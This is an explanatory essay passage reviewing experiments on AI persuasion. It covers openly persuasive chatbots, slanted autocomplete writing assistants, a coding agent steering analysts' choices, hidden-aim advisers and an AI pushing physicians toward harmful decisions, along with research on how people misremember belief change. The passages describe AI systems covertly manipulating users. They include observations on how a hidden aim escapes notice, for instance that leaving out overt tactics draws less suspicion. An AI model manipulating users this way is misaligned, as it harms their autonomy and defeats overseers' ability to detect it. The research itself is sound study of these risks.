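When restricted to human speed and length, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The restriction cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between human and AI persuaders. Consistent with this, the restriction lowered participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each, and their ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment by about half as much.

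The AI was more persuasive than the debaters because it could write nearly 300 words in under a second, not because it had rhetorical skill they lacked. Many of the human persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or attentive listening, and they did no better than those who had relied on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given reader. People may also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves.

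People can easily change their stated opinions in a survey, so the researchers also measured donations. Participants talked about the charity Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for it, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give away. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to type, and they might have done better speaking or on a doorstep. It is also easier to give away money just received from a researcher than to make a monthly payment.

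### Doubts about the role of facts

Chen and colleagues gave their models the same instruction to use facts and found no overall benefit. It helped Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Named sources and numbers had no significant association with changes of opinion. Urging the participant to do something, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive association. The change of opinion may have led to the urging, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who already seems to be changing their mind.

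In the *Nature* experiments, a chatbot became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts. Chen and colleagues reply that such a ban may damage a model's arguments in general. *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, shows how hard it is to remove only the facts. The version without facts was about a third shorter than the standard one, and its prompt also barred reasoning and alternative explanations.

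There is therefore good evidence that a model persuades by quickly supplying a lot of one-sided argument. It is less certain that checkable facts are what make the argument persuasive. GPT-5 was most persuasive when it was not instructed to include many facts, and restricting speed and length removed explanations and examples as well as facts.

### Persuasive models are less accurate

On average, 81 per cent of the claims in the *Science* experiments were accurate. Accuracy fell as the models became more persuasive. The newer version of GPT-4o was accurate 78 per cent of the time under other prompts and 62 per cent of the time when instructed to use facts. In the most persuasive combination of settings, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Rand attributes the drop in accuracy to models running out of good evidence for their side. He told Scientific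 American that a model then "has to start grasping at straws".

The falsehoods do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Another kind of training made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. A company that wanted to influence its users without getting caught could therefore train its chatbot to avoid false claims, and the chatbot might lose little persuasiveness, at least until it ran out of accurate arguments. Fact-checkers would find nothing to correct, but Rand points out that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as the Facebook stories about rare deaths after vaccination did.

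Readers are also poor at detecting the false claims. In the contests with debaters and canvassers, participants were hardly more likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). People felt they had learned a lot just as often from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

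A chatbot's lean can also show up in its errors. In the *Nature* experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) suggests that such persuasion may exploit imbalances in the information the models have learned. If so, a company could treat two candidates identically in its prompts and still misinform one side's audience more than the other's.

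### Why this is a poor method for hiding influence

The large effects come from conversations in which a model spends several minutes arguing for one side of a single issue. Anyone who read the transcript would see at once which side the model was on, and an auditor could count the claims for each. The voter in the earlier example, by contrast, asks why rents are rising and gets a balanced-looking answer with one party's arguments first. His assistant might add one or two extra claims for that party. At 0.30 points per claim, two would shift his view by about 0.6 points, and that estimate may be too high because the per-claim figure comes from conversations wholly devoted to persuasion.

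Newer models may make more checkable claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt as the *Science* experiments and counted 2.01 per message, nearly three times the earlier 0.70. The most obvious reason is the newer model, though the study did not compare models directly. An answer with more claims leaves more room for selection, because a reader who receives 15 true points will not easily notice that three important ones are missing. The additional claims also make open advocacy more obvious.

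Participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) explains, but their views still shifted. However, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was also less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people perceived it as politically biased. Hiding its aim can therefore make a chatbot more persuasive, but to keep that aim hidden it has to give up most of the long, one-sided argument that produced the large effects.

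### Paid attention and assigned topics

Every participant in these experiments had agreed to take part, and the researchers had picked the subject of nearly every conversation. Outside a study, someone bored by housing policy can close the window or ask about something else. Hackenburg and colleagues call this difference perhaps the most important limit on their results, because people may be least willing to have the long, dense conversations that persuade best. The ten policy positions they started with also had moderate public support, which left room for opinions to move in either direction.

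Experiments of this kind also measure an argument's effect before anyone has replied to it. During a real campaign, a voter who hears one side's case from a chatbot will hear the other side's from a neighbour or the evening news.

Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but that can't explain the whole effect, because a small part of it remained when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues questioned people again months later. In Velez and colleagues' field experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion had only a weak effect. A single open conversation in the same study, run as an ordinary survey experiment, had about ten times that effect, so the weak result can't be explained by participants being hard to persuade. The difference must come largely from what the chatbot was free to say and how often it had the chance to say it.

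The experiments also did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations on the same issue add up, so the results can't show whether a tenth conversation about rent control adds as much as the first. Many people in the contests with debaters and canvassers took part in several sessions, but each session within an experiment was on a different issue. A person could meet the same issue again in a later experiment, but the researchers leave the effect of that repetition to future work.

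Finally, these models were instructed to persuade people and had no other task. An ordinary assistant is usually helping with a task the user has requested, such as summarizing a news story or drafting a letter to a landlord, and any slant has to fit within that task.

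## Influence built into help and advice

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to help her write to her council about a plan to cap rents. The assistant can influence what she writes without arguing with her about the plan. When she types "Rent caps would", it can suggest "discourage new building" instead of "let families stay put". It can list the landlords' objections before the tenants' hopes, or leave out that the cap would expire after two years. She can delete or add whatever she likes, but the assistant doesn't need to change the subject to influence her, because she asked for help with this letter.

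In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) use the term "latent persuasion" for the influence a writing assistant has by making some opinions easier to express than others. They liken it to a nudge. But unlike the order of options on a form, which anyone can see, the opinions a language model favors may be opaque to its users, to policymakers and even to its developers.

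### Suggested sentences

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to a post on an imitation Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided, and the others had an autocomplete assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Whenever a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the assistant suggested a continuation in grey text. The writer could accept it word by word, ask for a different one or keep typing. For half of the people with the assistant, hidden instructions made it argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half, that it is bad. In early trials the model tended to agree with writers who argued strongly against its assigned view, so the researchers inserted an extra instruction just before each writer's latest sentence.

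Independent judges then labelled the sentences. In the control group, 28 per cent of sentences argued that social media is good and 38 per cent that it is bad. People whose assistant favoured one of these views were twice as likely as the control group to argue for it, a shift of about 0.5 standard deviations in each direction.

Convenience explains some of this shift. Participants earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work, so they had an obvious reason to accept the assistant's suggestions, and the text of those who took less than 160 seconds shifted most. But participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without any help and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant, and the writing of those who spent four to six minutes still shifted by 0.34 SD. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of single-word suggestions, cautions that paid participants have less reason than ordinary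 writers to make sure a suggested phrase says what they mean. People writing to their own council would presumably check suggestions more carefully.

The participants' own opinions moved less than their text. In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The shift was 0.22 SD for the favourable assistant and 0.19 SD for the critical one, less than half the shift in the writing. The researchers had not asked for opinions beforehand because they worried that doing so might commit people to their answers. They asked afterwards what people had thought before the task, but the assistant had slightly shifted those answers too.

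Few participants noticed the assistant's lean. Ten per cent of those who agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Only about a fifth of them thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, compared with 34 per cent of those who agreed with it.

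Yet the suggestions were plainly one-sided. Raters examined a sample of the complete sentences the assistant had offered and found that 86 per cent supported the assigned side and 8 per cent were balanced. An auditor with a list of the suggestions would have spotted the lean in minutes, but the writers saw them one at a time while composing their own sentences and had no reason to tally them. One-sided argument seems to reveal the aim of an openly persuasive chatbot, but it may not reveal the aim of a writing assistant, because the user is busy writing.

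### How a suggestion becomes the writer's own idea

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens in those pauses. They had people write on the same subject with a similar slanted assistant, then interviewed 19 of them while replaying each person's session on screen. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions.

In the standard psychological account of writing, a person searches memory for ideas, puts them into words and then judges the result. With the assistant, the writer started by judging a suggestion, which appeared about two seconds after she stopped typing, often before she had worked out what she wanted to say. If she agreed with it, she continued from there. Topics the assistant suggested were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly, so a suggestion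 can influence what a writer covers even if she rejects its wording.

Suggestions can also lead writers to leave things out. Suppose a man would have started with the cousins abroad whom he knows only through social media. If the AI first suggests a sentence about cyberbullying, and he agrees with it, he may spend his five sentences on bullying and never mention the cousins. He has not changed his mind about them and has written nothing he thinks untrue. Bhat and colleagues compare the effect to agenda-setting, the power of newspapers and broadcasters to decide which subjects people think about.

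The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) quotes Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech, who worked on both studies, as saying that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". People feel they are expressing their own thoughts with some help.

It is less clear why their opinions also shift. Jakesch and colleagues consider three explanations. The assistant may supply arguments that the writers had not thought of. Writers may defer to it as they would to a knowledgeable person, and most participants did credit it with expertise, including many whose views it contradicted. Or people may infer what they believe partly from what they have just written, especially if they had no strong opinion before. The researchers doubt that new arguments were the whole cause, because the assistant slanted people's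 writing from the first sentence rather than increasingly as they took in its arguments. This is weak evidence, because a suggestion offered at the first pause would slant the first sentence whether or not it had convinced anybody.

### Autocomplete on the death penalty

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues tested the explanations further on subjects where people are harder to persuade. Their two experiments, with 2,582 participants, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Participants again used an autocomplete assistant that favoured one side as they wrote about issues such as the death penalty, fracking, standardised tests and whether felons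 should vote.

Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's side by roughly half a point on a five-point scale (Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*). That is about as far as one openly persuasive conversation moved people on universal basic income in Velez and colleagues' study. The topics differ, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that influence through writing help has to be weak.

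Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the biased suggestions changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did, and that the effect held across topics and among participants of all political leanings. If new information were the main cause, reading the arguments should have worked about as well. The researchers' explanation, according to Digital Watch, is that users in effect write the biased view themselves. Particle.news adds that people's attitudes shifted even when they did not accept the suggested text, which seems to contradict that explanation. Both can be true if, as Bhat and colleagues found, people take up a suggested idea and put it in their own words.

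Most participants again judged the suggestions reasonable and did not recognise that their attitudes had changed. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling people about the assistant's bias, either before they wrote or in a debriefing afterwards, did not stop the shift. Disclosure does make chatbots that argue openly less persuasive. The difference may be that people can discount a biased argument they have read, whereas people who have written a biased essay would have to work out which of their own sentences they would have written without the assistant.

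Even readers who correctly discount biased advice can't recover the information it leaves out. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical economics paper, models a well-informed AI that values both accuracy and how well off the person it advises feels. This gives the AI an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the person would like to believe. People who underestimate this incentive mistake flattery of their politics for information. People who understand it see through the predictable part of the tilt, but they still learn less because the AI's messages depend less on the facts.

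Naaman told Science News, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, that few people realise AI is pushing them to think a certain way, and called it "the subtlest of manipulations". The article concedes that this may not matter much for a banal email. But text about public policy can expose readers who never used the assistant to its slant, and in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment the assistant shifted what participants wrote more than it shifted their own opinions.

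### Experts choosing between defensible options

One might expect an experienced professional to resist such influence. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

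The participants had to estimate what an advisory service had done for the farms of a fictional cooperative, then recommend whether to extend it to every farm or close it down. On the way they faced several choices on which competent analysts disagree. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, gives the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
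| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
| How to weight farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | Close it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured. A hidden prompt told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way (KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026)). Because the agent's preference was random, any tendency of participants to match it must come from the agent's influence.

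On the four technical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Even participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026) reports that the effect did not reliably vary with research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI.

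The agent had less success when it argued for a final recommendation. The side it argued for made a difference of only 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069, meaning that luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100). But it may not have needed to argue for a recommendation, because the cooperative's board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3 or 4 per cent, and the technical choices help determine whether the estimate reaches that level. From the coin flips on those choices alone, the researchers could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent by always guessing the more common one. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, someone who wants the service closed can influence the recommendation without arguing for closure, by suggesting a way to measure yield that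 favours it.

Afterwards, the participants remembered most of their decisions correctly, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

KIberblick's headline says that the experts followed the agent without noticing, which is more than these figures show. People asked to justify a method normally give their reasons without saying where they heard them, and an analyst who learned the same argument from a textbook would probably not mention the textbook. Some participants may have known that they were taking the agent's advice. Their sense that the recommendation was their own was also partly justified, since the agent's direct push on it had no clear effect.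 But they seem to have missed how far the earlier choices had settled the recommendation. Whatever the analysts noticed, their silence is a problem for anyone checking the work later, because a reader of their reports would find a sound argument for each choice and little sign that an agent had supplied it.

People usually judge such influence by how it feels. A columnist in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a colleague who uses AI comments but does not feel "beholden" to them. The columnist admits to judging the same way, by whether AI seems to be an influence, without collecting evidence. Turner similarly concludes from the trial that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its effect on their work.

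There are good reasons not to read too much into the 86 per cent figure. The trial had 50 participants and one task, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 had started. Both options were defensible every time, so following the agent was never a mistake. Analysts had an hour, a fictional client and advice from a competent agent, so giving way on how to weight farms may have been a sensible use of their time. Herdagdelen and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people were persuaded or simply went along. An analyst who accepted yield per hectare for this task could return to her usual measure afterwards.

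Working alone would also have had disadvantages for her. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious errors of method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with AI. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. A fabricated video offers its viewers no such benefit. People have good reason to keep consulting an assistant that helps this much, and its slant can influence them each time they do.

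In the trial, coin flips decided which way each analyst was pushed, so the leans largely cancelled out across the group. A commercial model's default preferences would not cancel out in this way. IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that many teams using one model could reach a false consensus, in which ten apparently independent analyses agree because the same agent suggested the same measure to all of them. Such agreement would be little better than one opinion, whereas agreement among ten experts is ordinarily strong evidence. A reviewer who used the same model might not notice the problem.

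### Advisers with a hidden aim

The agent in that trial had been told to be honest, and neither of its options was bad for the user. By contrast, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied advisers that worked against the people they advised. Its 233 participants considered everyday problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each problem had four possible answers, one of which was clearly the best for the person described. The worse answers included buying a product that did not exist or one that locked the buyer into a subscription, and coping through avoidance or self-blame.

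Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One adviser was neutral. A second had a hidden aim. Its prompt awarded 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular inferior option, 50 for another inferior option and none for the best one (Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026)). A third had the same aim plus established manipulation tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency. The advisers had the participant's personality profile.

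*PNAS* published the study in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that, in the published version, a hidden aim raised preference for the inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. The table gives more detailed results from the 2025 version, where the increase for emotional decisions was closer to 30 points.

| | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
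|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial decisions** | | | |
| Switched to a worse option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Found the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned a possible ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional decisions** | | | |
| Switched to a worse option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
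| Found the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned a possible ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

Even with the neutral adviser, more than a quarter of financial decisions moved to a worse option, so these preferences were not very stable to begin with. The hidden aim roughly doubled that share. The 2025 paper's abstract gives a higher figure for the neutral adviser, 35.8 per cent.

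The tactics did not reliably increase the adviser's influence, but in financial decisions more people were suspicious when it had them (28.9 per cent) than when it did not (13.2 per cent). Each group had only about 39 people, so the difference is about six people. Still, it suggests that a company with something to sell would do better to give its assistant a goal and leave out the guilt and urgency. The adviser with tactics also rarely invented information. It did so in 3.9 per cent of its replies about purchases, while it tried to make the user feel good in 29.8 per cent and diverted attention in 23.1 per cent.

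Sabour and colleagues describe the helpfulness ratings of the three advisers as comparable, which is fair for emotional decisions when the adviser used no tactics. In financial decisions, however, the drop from 97.5 to 78.9 per cent is noticeable. The researchers never asked participants directly whether the adviser might have had another motive, so those who raised the possibility were probably not the only ones who thought of it. Still, the ratings show that most users would have given a good review to an adviser that was working against them, and a company monitoring customer satisfaction would have seen little sign of a problem.

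The choices were hypothetical, but a later experiment came closer to real professional decisions. For *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, to make diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases from that field. Each physician used the same model in two conditions without knowing it. In one, the model steered them towards options an expert panel considered correct, and in the other towards options the panel considered harmful.

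With the helpful version, physicians made the harmful choice at 2 per cent of the 2,485 decision points where the model was steering. With the hostile version, they made it at 49 per cent, and the share of correct decisions fell from 83 to 25 per cent. Clinical experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it and two reported suspecting systematic steering.

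These physicians had a much firmer basis for judging the advice than a shopper choosing a fitness tracker, because other specialists agreed on the right answers to the cases. A quarter of those who made harmful decisions reported something odd, but almost none thought it was a deliberate attempt to influence them. Doctors who get a strange recommendation from software usually assume the software has made a mistake. That is a reasonable guess about today's tools, but it also makes a hidden aim harder to discover.

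### Which results concern beliefs

Of these experiments, only the writing experiments measured opinions on public issues. They found shifts of about 0.2 standard deviations in opinions about social media and roughly half a point on a five-point scale for subjects such as the death penalty. The trials with analysts and physicians recorded what people chose, and Sabour and colleagues recorded which options people said they preferred in hypothetical situations. None of these three measured whether participants changed their views on anything outside the task.

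The figures for choices look much larger than those for attitudes, partly because of how researchers count. An analyst who considers both measures of yield equally good might follow the agent every time without changing any belief. The same influence would barely change the analyst's answers on a five-point attitude scale.

The comparison groups also differ. The 72 points among analysts and the 47 among physicians are gaps between two assistants pushing users in opposite directions. The analysts' shift was 36 points when measured from the 50 per cent expected by chance. The same calculation isn't possible for the physicians because their results don't include decisions made without AI. Jakesch and colleagues compared their assistants with no assistant, which gives a smaller number but one more directly useful to someone deciding whether to use an assistant.

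With those adjustments, the effects on choices are still large, and two conditions seem to contribute. The first is having to decide at once. The analysts, the physicians and the shoppers in Sabour and colleagues' study all needed an answer before the session ended, and the adviser could give them one. The second is lacking a firm view. People kept their original best choice more often in emotional decisions (29.9 per cent) than in financial ones (12.6 per cent), and the published effect of the hidden aim was also smaller in emotional decisions. In the experiment on social media, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions and more often saw that it was slanted.

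Expertise is a poor substitute for a firm view, though. The physicians and analysts knew their fields, but experience did not reliably help either group. A physician can know a great deal about neurocritical care and still be undecided about the patient on the screen.

The voter who asks about rents over a year meets neither condition on most days. When he asks why his rent went up, he has no decision to make. The effect on his beliefs is probably closer to that in the writing experiments than to the 86 per cent. It would be different if, the night before a poll, he asked the assistant to explain a ballot measure he had never heard of. He could vote as it suggested, and his vote would count even if he forgot the measure within a week.

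## Why people misjudge how far their views have moved

To notice that he has changed his mind about rent control, the voter in the earlier example has to compare what he thinks now with what he thought a year ago. He knows his current opinion, but he has to rely on memory for the old one unless he wrote it down or a friend can remind him of an argument they had. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, point out that people can say accurately how far an opinion has moved only if they remember where it started. Psychologists have tested such memories since the 1970s and found that people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

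### Memories of old opinions

*Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001) summarises an explanation that the psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989. When people try to recall what they used to think, they start from their present opinion and adjust it according to their general idea of how opinions change, rather than retrieving the old opinion. Most people expect their opinions to stay much the same in the short run, so they adjust very little unless they have a specific reason to think they have changed. Someone whose opinion has moved will then report something close to the new opinion as the old one.

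Ross used this theory to explain an experiment that Goethals and Reckman published in 1973. High school students gave their opinions on several social issues, including busing, the policy of racially integrating schools by sending children to ones further away. A couple of weeks later (according to the blog post *Our Secret Attitude Changes*), they discussed busing in small groups of like-minded students, each joined by a confederate of the researchers who argued hard for the opposite side. Wolfe and Williams report that the students shifted towards the confederate's position. When the students tried to recall their original opinions, their answers were closer to their new opinions than to the ones they had first given.

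Wolfe and Williams ran a similar test with written arguments. At the start of a semester, American undergraduates rated their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers invited back those with strong views on either side. About two months later, each student read a text of about 1,900 words that presented the evidence for one side, chosen at random. The students then rated their belief again and tried to recall their first rating. The table gives the averages, with the scale reversed where necessary so that 1 is always the strongest form of the student's original view and 5 means unsure.

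| Text | Before reading | After reading | "Before" as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (128 students)** | | | |
| Against the student's view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| For the student's view | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| **Second experiment (117 students)** | | | |
| Against the student's view | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| For the student's view | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In both experiments, students who read the opposing text moved by nearly 1.8 points but remembered moving only 0.44, a quarter of the actual change. These figures overstate the error somewhat. People picked for their extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time, whatever they read in between, and students who read a text they agreed with also misremembered their first answers as milder, by about 0.4 points. Allowing for that, roughly two thirds of the opposing text's effect on belief also appeared in the students'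 memories of their earlier beliefs, so they noticed about a third of it.

The students had good reason to suspect that their views had changed, because the instructions had told them that the text would argue one side. Those who understood or remembered the text better were no better at recalling their old views. Wolfe and Williams suggest that some students may never have had a settled view of spanking and formed one only when surveyed. The figures are averages, so some students may have remembered perfectly while others mistook their new opinion for their old one.

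### Recall over months and years

The same error appears in surveys that question the same people more than once. Lowenthal and Loewenstein describe a study by Niemi, Katz and Newman of Americans who stated their party identification in 1972 and again in 1976. About 22 per cent gave a different answer the second time, and 91 per cent of them said they had not changed. Among those whose answer stayed the same, 96 per cent correctly said so. At these rates, about 950 of every 1,000 respondents would report no change, and about 200 of those 950, or 21 per cent, would be wrong. That is hardly lower than the 22 per cent of all respondents who had changed, so a person's assurance that he hadn't changed was almost worthless as evidence.

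However, people sometimes give different answers to the same question without having changed their minds. The political scientist Philip Converse found in the 1960s that some people's answers to certain survey questions vary almost at random, so someone who ticked a box carelessly in 1972 may be right to say that his view hasn't changed since. This problem affects all the survey evidence, but it is much less serious in Wolfe and Williams' experiments, because careless answers would be equally common among the readers of both texts.

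Markus (1986), whose study Lowenthal and Loewenstein also describe, used interviews with parents and their children in 1973 and 1982 about subjects such as welfare spending and equality for women. The participants' views changed fairly little over the nine years, but they remembered even less change. The parents reported more change in themselves than the children did, although the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they had actually changed. Many people believe that everyone grows more conservative with age, and the parents may have applied that belief to themselves. Ross's theory can therefore explain imagined change as well as unnoticed change.

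Other people have reported changes that did not happen. In several experiments, participants read arguments on both sides of a controversy and said afterwards that their views had become more extreme. Wolfe and Williams note that ratings taken before and after the reading generally show no such shift. If a company asked its users whether its chatbot had changed their politics, they could miss a real change or report one that had not happened.

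Lowenthal and Loewenstein also asked people to predict how their views would change. They interviewed 163 registered voters in Pennsylvania during the 1996 presidential campaign, in August and again in October, about welfare reform, the environment and the two main candidates. The voters underestimated both how far their positions would move and how far they had moved. If people also underestimate how far their views will move when they use an AI assistant, they will see little reason to write those views down before they start.

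Forgetting explains only part of why people misjudge how far their views have moved. CIDRAP's *Partial recall* describes research in which people tried to remember answers they had given about the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 or 2021. Vaccinated people tended to overestimate how risky they had thought the disease was and how much they had trusted science, while unvaccinated people underestimated both. The errors were larger among people who identified more strongly with their vaccination status. They shrank somewhat when the researchers paid for accurate answers, which could not have happened if people had completely forgotten what they said.

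### People who defend answers they never gave

Researchers at Lund University in Sweden have given people false records of their own opinions. In their first experiment, in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers then sometimes showed them the other face as if they had chosen it. Many participants did not notice, and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. The researchers call this choice blindness. In studies published in 2012 and 2013, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, and participants accepted more than half of the reversed answers as their own. The researchers revealed the trick soon afterwards, so they could not tell whether it had a lasting effect.

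*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes two experiments, with 140 and 232 people. Participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 statements about Swedish politics, for example that the state should take over schools from local councils. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale, so that a person who had agreed now appeared to disagree. Participants read out each answer and said what it meant, and half of them also had to explain their reasons. They could change any answer that looked wrong. The researchers didn't tell them about the altered answers for a week.

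Participants let about half of the reversed answers stand. Minutes later, they rated the same statements again on paper. Across all reversed answers, including those people had corrected, opinions had moved 12 to 13 points further towards the false answer, on a 100-point scale, than on statements whose answers the tablet had not altered. A week later, the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. Where people had accepted a reversed answer, 41 per cent of their ratings in the first experiment and 47 per cent in the second were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original answer after a week. For statements with unaltered answers, the figures were 12 and 17 per cent.

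Nobody had tried to persuade these people, and the only arguments they heard for the new position were their own. Among the reversed answers they accepted, the shift was about 10 points larger when they had to give reasons. This comparison is not fully reliable because participants chose which answers to accept, and those who had to give reasons corrected slightly more of them. Across all the reversed answers, giving reasons made no significant difference to the shift.

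Participants were more likely to catch a reversed answer if their original view was strong and they were confident in it. People who did well on a short test of analytical reasoning also caught more. People who were more involved in politics did not, which fits the experiments on advice, where professional experience gave little protection.

These results also mean that people's ability to explain an opinion is poor evidence of where it came from. The Swedish participants could explain a position they had never taken, so it's less surprising that most of the analysts in the Claude Code trial repeated the agent's arguments and few mentioned the agent. An assistant that keeps notes on its users could also supply a false record, by telling the voter that he has always been sceptical of rent control. We can only guess how often people would accept this from a chatbot, because the Swedish participants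 were looking at what seemed to be their own marks on a scale, with an experimenter sitting beside them.

### Losing track of what one doesn't know

The voter would notice a change more easily if he had first admitted that he had no opinion. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, in which access to AI made people much less likely to admit that they didn't know. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

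In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. When nothing was at stake, people without AI were right on 27.5 per cent of questions and people with it on 9.2 per cent. Only one experiment measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

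Paying people ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten for each wrong one helped a little, as they consulted the AI less often and got more answers right. But even in an experiment that reminded people of the payments at every question, those with the AI declined to answer only 8 per cent of the questions, compared with 41 per cent for those without it. People also stopped saying "I don't know" when the AI's answer appeared on the screen without their asking.

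Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because its advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that. Newer models often got all but the hardest questions right, so someone who trusts a chatbot about a film may have good reason to. The drop in correct answers is stronger evidence of harm, because some people gave up answers they would have got right by themselves. Nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

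The experiments did not follow anyone's beliefs over time, and beliefs about the colour of a football kit differ from political opinions. If people respond in the same way to questions about policy, a voter who would have said he didn't know enough about rent control could form a confident view after one answer. He might later find it hard to believe that he ever lacked one.

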